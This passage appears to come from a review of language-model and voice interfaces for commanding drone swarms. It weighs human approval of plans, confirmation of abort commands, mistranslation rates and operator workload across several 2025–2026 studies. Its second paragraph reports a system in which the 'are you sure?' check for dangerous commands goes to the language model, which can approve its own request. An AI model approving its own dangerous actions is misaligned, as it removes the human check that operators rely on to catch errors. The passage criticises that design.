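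The approval screen summarized the plan in plain language and let the operator inspect the model's reasoning and the program itself, so the operator could see what the software had filled in. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes something similar for a robot vehicle that evacuates an injured soldier. The commander states the aim and the limits, and the vehicle replies with a "back brief" that gives the chosen route and the main constraints. Like a read-back in air traffic control, a back brief works only if the listener pays attention to differences, and a plan for 20 drones has many more details to check than a clearance.

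The approval also has to come from a person. In Ramos Silva and Burke's system, a dangerous command triggers an "are you sure?" message, but it goes to the language model, which can approve its own request.

Confirmation is hardest to get right for orders to stop. Ameri and colleagues' rules require it for critical commands, including "abort", even when the model is confident. This prevents a misheard word from ending a mission, but it delays an operator who has seen a drone heading for a power line. Ramos Silva and Burke never require confirmation for an emergency landing or return. For drones that can hover, a sensible compromise would be to hover at once on any word that might mean "stop", then ask whether to return. An unnecessary pause usually does little harm, though it could endanger a drone that is low on battery.

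Ameri and colleagues report a "catastrophic failure rate" for wrongly executed critical commands of 7.4 percent in clean audio and 15.3 percent in noise. These rates apparently don't include the benefit of confirmation, because a system that asked a person before every critical command couldn't carry one out without that person's approval. The figures are better read as the rate of dangerous mistranslations that operators would have to catch.

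### The case for voice

Breaking Defense points out that soldiers want their hands on their weapons and their eyes on their surroundings. Most people also talk faster than they type. A manual ground station makes the operator look away, much like a touchscreen in a car.

Some orders are impractical to enter by hand. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator needs 30 seconds to set one drone's route. Twenty drones would take ten minutes, by which time the first instructions might be out of date. In a search for survivors, people can die if an order comes too late. In Ji and colleagues' study, operators needed more than 21 minutes on average to complete a mission with only three drones by hand, and less than eight with the language model.

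*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports that drones given a single instruction found the incident they were looking for in 95.7 percent of 255 simulated missions. The researchers had not yet tested whether operators notice the system's errors.

In Ji and colleagues' experiment, workload was 71 points out of 100 when participants wrote a program by hand and 28 with the full system. The article is inconsistent about whether approving the plans raised or lowered workload, but both of its figures for the language model are well below 71. The advantage over an ordinary ground station is probably smaller, because most operators would use a map and menus, which is less demanding than writing a program.

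Part of the advantage may also come from giving higher-level orders rather than from speaking. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people rated their workload at 11.9 on a 21-point scale when they steered a robot directly, and at 9.7 when an interface let them give that robot broader commands for herding the other robots. A ground station where the operator draws a search area on a map could provide some of the same reduction in workload, and the operator could check the area the software had recorded before any drone took off.

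Language interfaces can also be slower. *Chat with UAV* (2025) compared a language interface with a traditional ground station by showing people recordings of both. The language model's delays weakened people's preference for the language interface in complex tasks with many steps, which also take the longest to enter by hand.

Practice may not make the software's response predictable. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) notes that the same instruction can produce different swarm behaviour at different times. A commander who has rehearsed an order ten times still needs to check the eleventh plan, and any comparison of voice with manual control should include the time this takes.
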